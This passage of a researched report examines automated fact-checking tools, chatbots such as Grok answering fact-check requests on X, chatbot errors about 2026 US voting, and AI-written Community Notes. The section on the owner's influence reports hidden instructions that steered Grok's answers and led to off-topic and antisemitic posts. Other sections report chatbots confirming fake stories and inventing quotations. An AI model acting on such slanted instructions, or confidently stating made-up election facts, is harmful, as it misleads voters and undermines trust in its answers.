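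Full Fact also used claim matching to search 76,663 Facebook posts by about 1,500 candidates. The tool looked for sentences with the same meaning as claims the charity had already checked. It found 311 repeats of six claims.

| Claim | Party repeating it | Posts | Posts after the fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour would raise working families' taxes by £2,000 | Conservative | 188 | 111 |
| Labour's Net Zero policy would cut energy bills by £300 | Labour | 43 | 8 |
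| Conservative plans would add £4,800 to mortgages | Labour | 39 | 29 |
| 7.8 million people are on health service waiting lists | Labour | 26 | 26 |
| Families are £5,883 worse off under Sunak | Labour | 9 | 1 |
| A Scottish benefit keeps 100,000 children out of poverty | Scottish National Party | 6 | 5 |

People could hardly have done this work by hand. At ten seconds a post, reading all the posts would have taken 213 hours, nearly half the time that staff and volunteers spent on all monitoring during the campaign. The search also showed that candidates published 180 of the 311 posts after Full Fact had checked the claim.

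The party totals are less informative. Full Fact reported that Conservative candidates made most of the repeats, but all 188 of theirs were of one claim, so the Conservative total would have been zero if that claim had not been in the archive. The tool could not count false claims that nobody had checked, and Full Fact did not publish the number of posts it searched for each party. It also did not report how many matches were wrong, how many repeats the tool missed, or how it handled posts that quoted a claim to rebut it.

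The dates also do not show whether a fact-check made candidates stop repeating a claim. Full Fact published its check on waiting lists before the first of the 26 posts about them, so all 26 came after it. The £300 claim has the opposite pattern, perhaps because the check came late. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare the daily rate of repeats before and after each check with the rate for similar unchecked claims.

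Full Fact wrote to four parties 14 times during the campaign about false or misleading claims, in some cases within minutes. The Green Party corrected its manifesto, and two Labour candidates made corrections. Automated transcripts may have helped with the faster letters, but people chose which claims to pursue and wrote the letters.

A result in Full Fact's *The AI Election* (2024) suggests that the tools need more checking than they got. A program sorted the sentences of each party's manifesto by type and counted 576 predictions in Labour's and 70 in the Liberal Democrats'. That would make 36% of Labour's sentences predictions but only 6% of the Liberal Democrats', while the other three parties ranged from 24% to 32%. The Liberal Democrat figure is hard to believe, because a manifesto is mostly about what a party will do. The program may have missed pledges written in an unusual form, such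 as bullet points without "we will". Having people label 100 sentences from each manifesto would have shown whether the figure was wrong, and would have taken a day or two.

Before this campaign, Full Fact had tested its tools during elections in five African countries, including Senegal and South Africa. Nyariki (2025) reported in *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* that more than 40 fact-checking organisations in over 30 countries had used the tools by late 2025. During Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, fact-checkers used them to track and debunk viral claims. These records show adoption but don't include counts of claims found or hours saved.

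### Chequeado and Aos Fatos

In Argentina, Chequeado's program Chequeabot scans transcripts from media organisations and suggests claims for its journalists to check. About one in five of Chequeado's fact-checks began with a claim the program had found, according to a 2019 Poynter article cited in AllSides' *Fact-checkers use automation to maximize their impact* (2021). This is one of the few figures that connect a tool to published fact-checks. But the journalists might have found some of those claims anyway, especially the ones in prominent speeches, so the share of fact-checks that depended on the program could be anywhere from zero to a fifth.

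Chequeado also worked with Full Fact on a three-part system that detects claims, matches them to earlier checks and looks up statistics. Abels (2022) reports in *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* that Chequeado had used a prototype internally to check presidential speeches. Journalists still decided what to publish. At the conference Abels covered, Chequeado gave no figures for accuracy or time saved.

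The statistics tool could affect which claims staff choose to check. Kate Wilkinson of Full Fact said at the same conference that if a tool indicated which claims were more likely to be false, staff could avoid spending time on claims that turned out to be true. Leaving out true claims would make every politician's published record look worse, and the effect would be uneven if official statistics covered one party's favourite subjects better than the other's.

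The Brazilian fact-checker Aos Fatos has mostly used automation to track how false claims spread online, and had published more than 50 reports on the subject by 2022. It also runs a chatbot called Fátima, launched in 2019 and later connected to OpenAI's models, as Nieman Lab reported. In *Essa informação é verdadeira ou não, Fátima?*, Pessôa Neto and Bomfim (2024) independently tested the newer version, but on that year's floods in southern Brazil rather than an election.

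Aos Fatos's newest tool, Fact Match, is close to what Squash tried to do. It listens to live debates, interviews and podcasts, compares what people say with Aos Fatos's archive, and alerts journalists and interviewers. Paris Peace Forum's *Fact Match* (2026) describes it as tested internally and due for use in Brazil's 2026 presidential election. Sending the alert to an interviewer avoids the confusing pop-ups, because the interviewer can judge whether the match is right and put the question to the candidate. However, the interviewer has to make that judgement alone, on live air, within a few seconds.

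### Check and tips sent by WhatsApp

None of these monitoring tools can read private messages. Wilkinson said in PoliticsHome's *New AI Tool Lets You Test Whether Politicians Repeat False Claims* that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp would remain a challenge for Full Fact's software, although false claims tend to spread from one channel to another. Check, a system from the non-profit Meedan, instead asks people to send in messages they have received.

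During Mexico's 2018 election, journalists in the joint project Verificado answered tips from the public by hand. Many people asked about the same claim, so staff copied and pasted the same fact-check into each reply. Tom Trewinnard of Meedan, interviewed in *Check uses automation to improve fact-checking during elections*, said this limited how many claims the project could check, because it had to assign people just to reply.

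For India's 2019 election, Meedan automated replies to people who sent in claims to be checked. A fact-checker still researched each new claim and chose the verdict. When someone later sent in the same claim or a nearly identical one, the software replied with the finished check and an image the sender could forward. People submitted more than 70,000 links, claims and memes in eight weeks, or about 1,250 a day.

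Here, once one person has asked about a claim, the software decides which answer everyone else who asks receives. If it mistakes a message about 40,000 teaching jobs for one about 40,000 factory jobs, the sender receives an accurate verdict on a different claim, and no editor sees the exchange. Meedan reported the number of submissions but not how many received an answer or how many automatic replies were wrong.

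Check keeps a list of who received each verdict, which gives it an advantage over a website when a verdict turns out to be wrong. Trewinnard said the system could notify every recipient as soon as a team made a correction, whereas in Mexico it was hard to track who had been sent what. In the earlier example of the wrong verdict on factory jobs, a team could use such a list to notify nearly everyone who had asked. However, Meedan designed the images to be forwarded, and the team could not notify people who received the image that way.

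### The elections of 2026

Before the May 2026 elections in Scotland, Wales and parts of England, Full Fact (2026) planned to repeat its search of candidates' posts and extend it to Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. It also opened a WhatsApp tip line, which may bring in claims that the monitoring tools miss.

Full Fact offered its tools to US newsrooms at reduced prices ahead of the November midterms. The tools now score the harm a claim might do, based on how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. A false message about where to vote would score high because it could keep people from the polls. The score could work less well for ordinary campaign claims. A misleading figure about factory jobs prompts no immediate action, so it might rank below a health hoax even in the last week of a campaign.

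Gigafact, an American network, uses AI to search political audio for claims and passes them to local newsrooms, which decide whether to publish a short yes-or-no answer. According to Gigafact's *Our impact*, the aim is to examine speech that nobody might otherwise have reviewed. Before the 2024 election, Wisconsin Watch checked a podcast claim that Tony Wied, a candidate, had lobbied to raise gas prices. Ryan lists newsrooms in Connecticut, North Dakota and California as other members. Gigafact is the most direct attempt to fill the gaps in local coverage, and it does not depend on an archive because a reporter researches each claim.

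The best-known American fact-checkers concentrated on a few midterm races. FactCheck.org monitored the closest contests for Congress, according to *Common Themes in the 2026 Midterms* (Robertson, Farley and Cuno-Booth, 2026), published the day before the vote. PolitiFact says it worked with local newsrooms and regularly covered the Senate races in Michigan and Georgia. In August its midterm scorecard, *2026 Midterms*, listed 34 checks, roughly as many as the Duke team estimated a program like Squash would need for one candidate. PolitiFact's archive also holds older checks of some of these politicians, but a claim-matching tool would have been of little use in a safe seat. No one appears to have published results yet from any automated tool used in the midterms.

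### What journalists did with the help

Duke sent fact-checkers, including those at The Washington Post, The New York Times and the Associated Press, a daily email of claims from television and Twitter. *Fact-checking automation with a human touch* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) says the email listed the sentences with the highest ClaimBuster scores from each source. Fact-checkers used it less than the Duke team had hoped. It looked the same every day and included remarks by television reporters, who were of little interest to fact-checkers.

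In September 2019 Duke hired a student to pick one or two claims from the list and write a livelier email about them. The first email was about a Biden campaign post saying that the Obama administration had ended workplace immigration raids. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True. A similar service in North Carolina had led to many published checks in 2018. An editor who had once worked at the local newspaper chose the tips for that service.

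The student's emails were shorter and better written than the automatic ones and came from a person, but Duke did not test which of these differences mattered. Before concluding that journalists need a human curator, a developer could easily try cutting the automatic list to two claims and leaving out the television reporters.

Other evidence suggests that the tools concentrate on a part of the job that fact-checkers find less pressing. Vera Files' *Global fact checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* reported that most organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey used AI mainly for gathering information and translation. Truth Teller, Squash, Chequeabot and the Duke emails all dealt with finding or matching claims. In the interviews described earlier, from *Misinformation as a harm*, fact-checkers also wanted a way to decide which claims were urgent. Full Fact's harm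 score addresses that need, but no one has published a comparison of its rankings with editors' rankings.

At the conference that Abels covered, Rubén Míguez of the Spanish fact-checking organisation Newtral said its software followed 400 politicians on Twitter and saved 90% of the time spent on political monitoring. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the newsroom's time went to monitoring. If monitoring takes up a tenth of a newsroom's hours, the software saves 9% of its total time, and if monitoring takes up half, it saves 45%.

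### Money and political pressure

These tools depend on organisations that are losing money and staff. Ryan reports that more than 30 fact-checking projects closed in 2025 and only ten opened. Among those that closed was The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, one of the three sources that Squash had searched. The paper dropped it after its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. The column's existing checks are still useful for the claims they cover, but it no longer checks new ones.

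In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), 76% of organisations called their finances vulnerable or in crisis, although 62% gained audience in 2025. Grants replaced Meta as their largest average source of revenue. PolitiFact, with about 20 fact-checkers, has begun selling research to businesses, according to INMA's *Everyone Needs a Fact-Checker* (2026).

Funding for a fact-checking tool can end quickly, as it did at Full Fact. In 2024 the charity received more than £1 million of its £2.9 million income from Google or Google-supported funds, including £443,482 for its AI software. In October 2025 it announced that all of this funding had ended. It cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. In *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026), its head of public affairs says it probably publishes fewer checks than a year earlier.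 Full Fact owns the software and is still developing it, but a claim-matching tool becomes less useful when it has fewer new checks to search, even if the software improves.

The charity Full Fact (2025) blamed Google's decision on a perceived need to please the Trump administration, though Google may have had other reasons. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that Google also decided in 2025 to end its support for ClaimReview, the tags that help search engines and programs such as Squash find fact-checks. Google described the change as a way to simplify search results, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust*. If fact-checkers stop adding the tags because readers no longer see the benefit, tools that rely on them will find fewer matches.

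Political pressure on fact-checkers goes beyond funding. About 30% of the organisations in the network's survey reported pressure or interference from governments, and almost two-thirds reported harassment. Threats over an investigation forced Rosie Pioth, the founder of Fact-Check Congo, to leave her country. Jacobson (2026) reported in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, spoke at the fact-checkers' annual conference in June 2026 about attacks by politicians trying to avoid accountability and about AI-generated summaries that were undercutting fact-checkers' business. A country where fact-checkers cannot work safely will also have few published fact-checks, so a tool that matches new claims against them will find little on the people in power.

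### Reading accounts written by the builders

Builders know what went wrong inside a tool and have little reason to invent failures, so Adair's account of the road permit and Duke's admission that journalists ignored its emails are among the most reliable findings in this field. Builders' judgements of success deserve more caution. Before the 2019 speech, Adair said he would be happy if anything popped up at all. The day after, he called the results "stunning", although 14 of the 20 pop-ups had missed.

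Published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Duke published an account of its work on Squash, but the Post did not publish its lessons from Truth Teller, and other newsrooms may have dropped tools without announcing it. Few assessments are independent. Knight Science Journalism's *The Truth Teller* judged early demonstrations to be far from what had been promised, but its writer had to disclose that the Knight Foundation supported both the tool and the website publishing the criticism.

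Some of the missing figures would take almost no work to collect. Each match that an editor rejects in a program like Gardener is a recorded error, so a newsroom could publish its tool's precision after each debate. Measuring recall takes more work, because someone has to read the whole transcript and search the archive to find repeated claims that the tool missed.

To measure whether a tool leads to more fact-checks, a newsroom could withhold the tool's alerts on randomly chosen days of a campaign and count the checks it published from each day's speeches. If it published an average of 5 checks from days with alerts and 4.8 from days without, the tool would add 0.2 checks a day, even if one of the five began with an alert. A single campaign has too few days to measure a difference that small, so several newsrooms would need to run the same trial and combine their results.

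## Chatbots that the public asks for fact-checks

Anyone on X can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and usually get an answer within a few minutes from Grok, a chatbot developed by xAI. Users, rather than journalists, choose the claims, and no editor reviews the answers before they appear. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. Perplexity, an AI search company, has run a similar account on the platform.

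The fullest record of these requests is *@Grok Is This True?* by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which also contains the survey experiment described earlier. It covers all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent the two chatbots between February and September 2025, about 7,000 a day. A September 2026 version of the paper gives a lower total of 1,555,275. By comparison, Full Fact's staff and volunteers published 217 verdicts during the whole 2024 British campaign.

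### What people ask

Fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) report a higher share, 17.8%, after using an LLM to classify 169,137 prompts from Grok's first 12 weeks on X by purpose. Another 36.6% were classified as requests for information, 12.5% as debate and 9.9% as humour. Their sample covered all languages and a shorter period, which may explain part of the difference. Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges, slightly more often than entertainment.

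Bobek and colleagues also found that 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once, and concluded that many people try it but few use it heavily. Their sample is weak evidence for this because it contains only 169,137 exchanges from nearly three months. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reports that Grok published about 450,000 posts in four days of June 2025. So the sample must have missed most of Grok's posts, and someone who asked ten questions could easily appear in it once.

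Some users who ask "is this true?" are not looking for an answer. *Fact-check?* examines 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a random tenth of those that used one of four common phrases. An LLM judged 24.4% of the requests to be rhetorical or not to contain a question. Some users tag Grok to mock the post's author.

Few people see the answers. In the sample used by Bobek and colleagues, the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes or reposts. A chatbot on X therefore does little to correct a claim for the post's wider audience, but it does reach someone who has just read the post and cared enough to ask, which a fact-checking website usually can't do.

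### Whose posts they question

Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand, one of the researchers. Supporters of both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and Republicans were about twice as likely to have a post questioned. Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts.

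Republican and Democratic posts could draw different numbers of fact-check requests even if they were equally accurate. Suppose Republican posts get 20 million views and Democratic posts get 10 million, and one view in 20,000 leads a reader to ask Grok about the post. Grok would then get 1,000 requests about Republican posts and 500 about Democratic ones.

But extra views cannot explain the difference in ratings so easily, because they would raise *f* and *t* in the earlier formula by the same proportion. Four explanations remain:

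- Republican-leaning accounts may post more false claims.
- Their false posts may spread further than their true ones, compared with those of Democratic accounts.
- Users may be better at picking out false claims from Republican accounts, or more eager to question them.
- The chatbots may judge Republican posts more harshly.

Republicans also question Republican posts more often, so partisan hostility is unlikely to fully explain the requests. Republicans may see more of these posts, or they may want Grok to confirm a claim they like. Grok and Perplexity show the same pattern in their ratings, so a bias peculiar to one chatbot is unlikely to explain it, but the two could share a bias if they rely on the same news sites.

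Community Notes show a similar imbalance. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes an analysis of 281,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republican accounts wrote 60% of the posts that users proposed to correct and 70% of the posts that received a helpful note, which is one approved by raters who usually disagree with each other. This is better evidence of a real difference in accuracy than the requests to chatbots, because a helpful note needs support from both sides. But the notes came from the same platform, so differences in what users saw could have affected them too.

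None of these figures measures how honest either party's politicians are, because a Republican-leaning account can belong to anyone and a popular commentator may attract far more questions than a member of Congress. A fair comparison of politicians would still need the random sample described earlier.

### Requests follow attention

Users can ask only about posts they see. In June 2025 an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views, and users tagged Grok under it 353 times, or about once per 19,000 views. At that rate, a post with 2,000 views by a candidate for county sheriff would have about a 10% chance of receiving a request. Little-known politicians would therefore still get few fact-checks, much as they do when editors choose the claims.

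*Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes a public tracker that lists, for each day, the post that drew the most English-language fact-checks from Grok within 24 hours, together with a typical reply and any Community Note. Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok's answer to a single question about breaking news. But many requests under one post are a good sign that it contains either viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers.

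A newsroom could use the requests as tips, especially if it divided the number of requests under each post by the post's views. A local candidate's post with 10 requests and 10,000 views would have a request rate 19 times as high as the airport video's, but would rank too low by total requests to be noticed. But the method would be easy to abuse, because a campaign could have volunteers tag Grok under an opponent's posts.

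Bobek and colleagues are more hopeful about the range of claims. They suggest that people ask Grok more spontaneously than they request Community Notes, which mostly concern prominent accounts. In *Fact-check?*, 84.4% of the posts that users asked about had no note of any kind.

### Many of the questioned claims are true

Professional fact-checkers concentrate on claims that seem wrong, whereas users also ask about many claims that are true, at least if Grok's verdicts are roughly right. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts in *Fact-check?* and rated 51.4% of them true. For posts about politics, the share was 52.0%. When posts with mixed verdicts are included in the total, Grok rated about 41% true, whereas 11% of PolitiFact's articles rated a claim True or Mostly True.

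PolitiFact and X users choose from different claims for different reasons, so the difference does not mean that politicians are less honest than people on X. But user selection fills a gap. In the 2024 experiment with headlines, human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which professionals rarely get to do when most of what they publish is negative. Professionals can choose differently too. In one large collection, 73.7% of the checks by Wisconsin Watch, which gives yes-or-no answers to questions, confirmed the claim.

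The 51.4% figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, so the researchers ran a sample of the same posts through Perplexity's model. Among the claims Perplexity could resolve, its verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of the "false" ones. Using Perplexity's verdicts instead would have changed the overall share by only about one percentage point.

Users would find it hard to do such a check themselves, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

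### Agreement with fact-checkers

In 2025, Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply. For example, one gave a firm verdict and the other did not.

Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. The first results came from only 100 posts, while the paper's newer version used 188.

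| Agreement between | 100 posts | 188 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok and a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Perplexity and a fact-checker | 57.7% | not given |
| Two fact-checkers | 64.0% | 59.3% |

Each of these percentages has a margin of error of about ten points either way with 100 posts, and about seven with 188. The researchers first reported that both chatbots agreed with the professionals significantly less than the professionals agreed with one another, but in the larger sample Grok's agreement rate was only 1.4 points lower. This suggests that Grok was about as likely to agree with a fact-checker as a second fact-checker was, though a gap of several points remains possible.

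These figures do not mean that Grok was right 58% of the time or the professionals 59%. Claims could be rated true, false or uncertain, and a cautious fact-checker may answer "uncertain" where a bolder one answers "false". Earlier comparisons found that PolitiFact and Snopes almost never contradict each other on the same claim, but those organisations pick claims they can settle, whereas the hired fact-checkers had to rate whatever users had asked about. Claims chosen by users are probably harder for a tool to check than those in most of the tests described earlier.

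Agreement between chatbots is also poor evidence that a verdict is right. According to a false story in June 2025, flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard reported that the X accounts of Grok and Perplexity both rated it true, and that six of the 11 leading chatbots it tested repeated the story as fact.

In another comparison, the two chatbots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes contributors had labeled misleading (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). Some of these ratings are probably not errors. In *Fact-check?*, 37.4% of the notes displayed on posts that Grok had rated true dealt with framing, missing context or details, and did not dispute the main claim. For example, if a candidate correctly says that the state lost 40,000 factory jobs but omits the 25,000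 it regained, Grok could rate the post true and note writers could label it misleading.

Grok's verdicts matched the fact-checkers' more often when Renault and colleagues sent it the 100 posts through xAI's API than when it replied from its public account on X. Tests through the API may therefore overstate the quality of the answers people get on X.

### Hundreds of answers about one fake video

The airport video shows what can go wrong when news is only hours old. It circulated after Iran's retaliatory strikes on Israel in June 2025, and the person who posted it insisted it was real. The lab's researchers, Ponce de Leon and Chenrose, examined Grok's 312 replies to people who asked about it.

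Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, sometimes because Grok reported words that were not in the video. Grok gave contradictory answers within the same minute. If each answer had an independent 31% chance of confirming the damage, two people who asked the same question would have received conflicting answers about 43% of the time, and neither would have had reason to suspect it without reading the other's reply.

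As in Full Fact's tests, the answers improved after people had done the checking, in this case by writing a Community Note that identified the video as fake. Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its earliest known appearance and used it as evidence 67 times, although some replies still called the footage real. It is therefore worrying that users wrote fewer notes after Grok arrived on X.

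Real news reports did not always help Grok identify fake footage. It cited genuine coverage of the strikes on Tel Aviv, from CNN and other outlets, as a reason to believe another AI-generated video, which showed buildings collapsing in the city. The reports showed that Iran had attacked Tel Aviv, but not that the video was authentic. Grok was more reliable on a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

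Grok had similar problems during the 2026 war with Iran. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reported that Grok repeated falsehoods as people turned to X for news. X also pays some users according to the views and reactions their posts attract, which rewards convincing fakes. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) is more mixed. It found that Grok missed some manipulated material but answered accurately in other cases and cited professional fact-checkers. Both reports describe individual cases without giving an error rate, so they cannot show whether Grok had improved since 2025.

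War footage differs from campaign speech, where fact-checkers can often compare a politician's figures with published statistics on the same day. The closest equivalent to war footage in an election is a fake recording of a candidate in the last days before the vote, or a rumour about a polling station on polling day.

### The owner's influence

A company can change its chatbot's answers for every user at once, and election officials have used this to get an error fixed. In August 2024, Grok was giving false information about ballot deadlines, and five American secretaries of state wrote to Musk asking for changes. Grok then began putting a link to the official site Vote.gov above its answers to election questions, the magazine CJR reported. The chatbot had repeated the false deadlines for more than a week, according to the Brennan Center.

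In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok started bringing up the persecution of white people in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing the chatbot's instructions. In July, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, the company deleted an instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

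xAI's explanations for February and May may be accurate, but for a voter it makes little difference whether an owner or an employee changed the instructions. The line about Musk and Trump would have excluded much of the evidence for checking two of the most prominent political figures on the platform.

There is less evidence of a lasting slant in Musk's favour. Grok rates Republican posts as false more often than Democratic ones, and Mantzarlis found that it still relies on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. It also took much the same positions as GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on ten polarising statements, according to PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*. But in the Forum AI test described earlier, Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right. Ten statements are too few to establish whether Grok is slanted, and a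 chatbot can take mainstream positions on broad questions while slanting its answers about particular people.

Averages over many months would also hide a short intervention. If a company changed its chatbot's answers about one candidate for the last two days of a campaign, those days would make up about 1% of a six-month study. Outsiders could catch such a change by asking a fixed set of questions about each candidate several times a day and publishing any sudden shift. The published instructions would help explain the shift only if the company published every change promptly.

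### Questions about voting in the 2026 midterms

Most people use chatbots in private, where no one else can see or correct the answers. Researchers therefore have to send the chatbots test questions. In 2026, the results varied widely with the kind of question.

Chatbots rarely affirmed familiar falsehoods when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested models from six developers, including Grok 4.3, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). For each state it studied, ISD asked 15 ordinary questions about how, when and where to vote, and five that contained disputed claims or concerned past controversies. No model affirmed the misleading claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%. ISD cites similar findings from other researchers, including the Brennan Center's August 2026 brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel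 Election Disinformation?*

Chatbots did much worse when they had to supply exact details. In a Forum AI test of eight models, reported by the news agency AFP, nearly 40% of the answers about the election contained at least one factual error. *Kunstig intelligens skaber nye problemer ved det amerikanske valg* (2026), the version of the report published by the Danish fact-checker Tjekdet, adds that the models made more mistakes about how to vote than about the candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November, election day, as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the real deadline was a week earlier. Claude confused Don Davis, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina, with someone else and said he had run a school district. The models also attributed hundreds of invented quotations to candidates, officials and observers.

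A review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides also found that chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%, according to *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026). Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* mentions research before Scotland's May 2026 election in which chatbots answered 34% of questions incorrectly.

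These error rates are consistent with ISD's 4%. Many websites have debunked the familiar claims about stolen elections, so a chatbot has plenty of text to draw on. Ballot deadlines vary by state and year, and the names and careers of minor candidates may appear on only a few pages. A chatbot could therefore give a voter a good answer about a national conspiracy theory and then a wrong date in the same confident tone.

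Chatbots are also weak at checking new falsehoods. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who doubted the video and asked one of these tools about it could have become more convinced that it was true.

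### How many voters ask, and whom they trust

About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, but only 13% use them to get news, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% were very or somewhat likely to ask a chatbot about candidates and 58% were very unlikely to. The share who were likely to ask was 21% among voters under 35 and 8% among those over 65.

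Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure for Britain, estimating that up to 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot to find information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. Their estimate is based on what people reported doing, while the American poll asked what people expected to do, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether use grew.

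Many more voters may read AI-written answers without looking for them. In the American poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Google often puts an AI summary above its results, though nobody knows how many political searches produce one.

caucusai argues that the 15% who seek out chatbots could decide a close race. For that to happen, the answers would have to push voters mostly in one direction. If chatbots persuaded 1% of this group to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.3 percentage points. Undecided voters, who are presumably the easiest to influence, were less likely to plan on using a chatbot, at 9%.

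In the same poll, 36% said the candidates themselves were more accurate than AI tools, and 14% said the reverse. Another 14% rated them equally accurate, and 36% thought neither was accurate. Candidates are a low standard for AI to meet, but this result does not show how people would choose between a chatbot and a professional fact-checker. Glauser notes that researchers have studied public views of AI fact-checks far less than views of human ones.

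In a September 2026 poll for *Fact-check?*, 1,000 American adults estimated how often Grok rates the claims it checks as true. The median answer was 45% to 54%, close to the real figure for true-or-false verdicts. People apparently do not expect Grok to reject nearly every claim, though the poll does not show whether they would believe Grok.

Some users trust Grok only when it agrees with them. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a dispute over photographs during the 2025 protests in Los Angeles. Two days after Grok corrected itself, one user still insisted that the pictures came from Afghanistan and complained that Grok was "full of it". Researchers who ask people only whether they trust AI would miss this. They would learn more by showing people a chatbot's verdict against their own candidate, then asking whether they believe it and whether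 they would check it elsewhere.

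## Fact-checking notes written by AI on X

X shows a Community Note under a post only after raters who usually disagree have found the note helpful. Everyone can then read it there, whereas a reply from Grok mostly reaches the person who asked for it. X began accepting notes written by AI in September 2025, and by June 2026 AI tools were writing more than half of the notes it displayed.

### How a note becomes visible

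Contributors propose notes, and other contributors rate them helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's main scoring program does not simply average the ratings. It fits this formula to every rating in the system, where *u* is a rater and *n* is a note:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) explains the terms. *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the program works out from who has agreed with whom. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice *f*ᵤ matches the rater's political leaning, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right. When left-leaning raters approve of a left-leaning note, the product of the two viewpoints accounts for much of their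 approval. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint does not explain. To be displayed, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass a few other checks.

Suppose the typical rater gives 0.4 to an average note, and every rater's viewpoint is either −1 (left) or +1 (right).

| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
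| Note A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Note B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

For each note, *i*ₙ is the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, minus 0.4. If three quarters of Note B's raters are on the left, its average rating is 0.80 and it would easily win a majority vote, but X still does not display it.

Note A qualifies only once it has enough ratings. The program shrinks scores based on few ratings towards zero, roughly by multiplying them by *k*/(*k* + 9), where *k* is the number of ratings. Note A would score 0.35 after 20 ratings and 0.41 after 40, even if raters liked it equally well throughout. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes with good enough ratings but too few of them. Of those at least six months old, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

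Only about 9% of notes become visible, on average 26 hours after the post. Most of the others keep the status "needs more ratings". The name is misleading because the status covers both notes that few people have rated and notes with dozens of ratings whose support came mainly from one side, as R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains.

### How AI writers enter

An AI writer is a tool that finds posts, drafts notes and submits them through a connection X provides. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which owns X, so they are assessing their own product.

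Before submitting notes for rating, a new AI writer must submit 50 test notes. Almost all of the links in these notes must work, almost none of the notes may be abusive, and a model must predict that raters will find enough of them relevant and free of opinion. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to submit notes for rating and 19 were still active in 2026.

AI writers can only write notes on posts in feeds that X builds from users' requests. The smallest feed contains the roughly 430 posts a day with the strongest demand for a note. The largest contains about 24,400 a day and can include a post because of a single indirect signal, such as someone asking Grok about it. Requests matter less for people, who can write about any post they see. *Request a Note* (2025) found that human notes usually came before a post's fifth request, although requests did draw the most successful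 writers towards political posts. In June 2026, even the largest feed contained only 73.4% of the posts that had helpful notes written by people, so AI writers could not have written notes on the other 26.6%.

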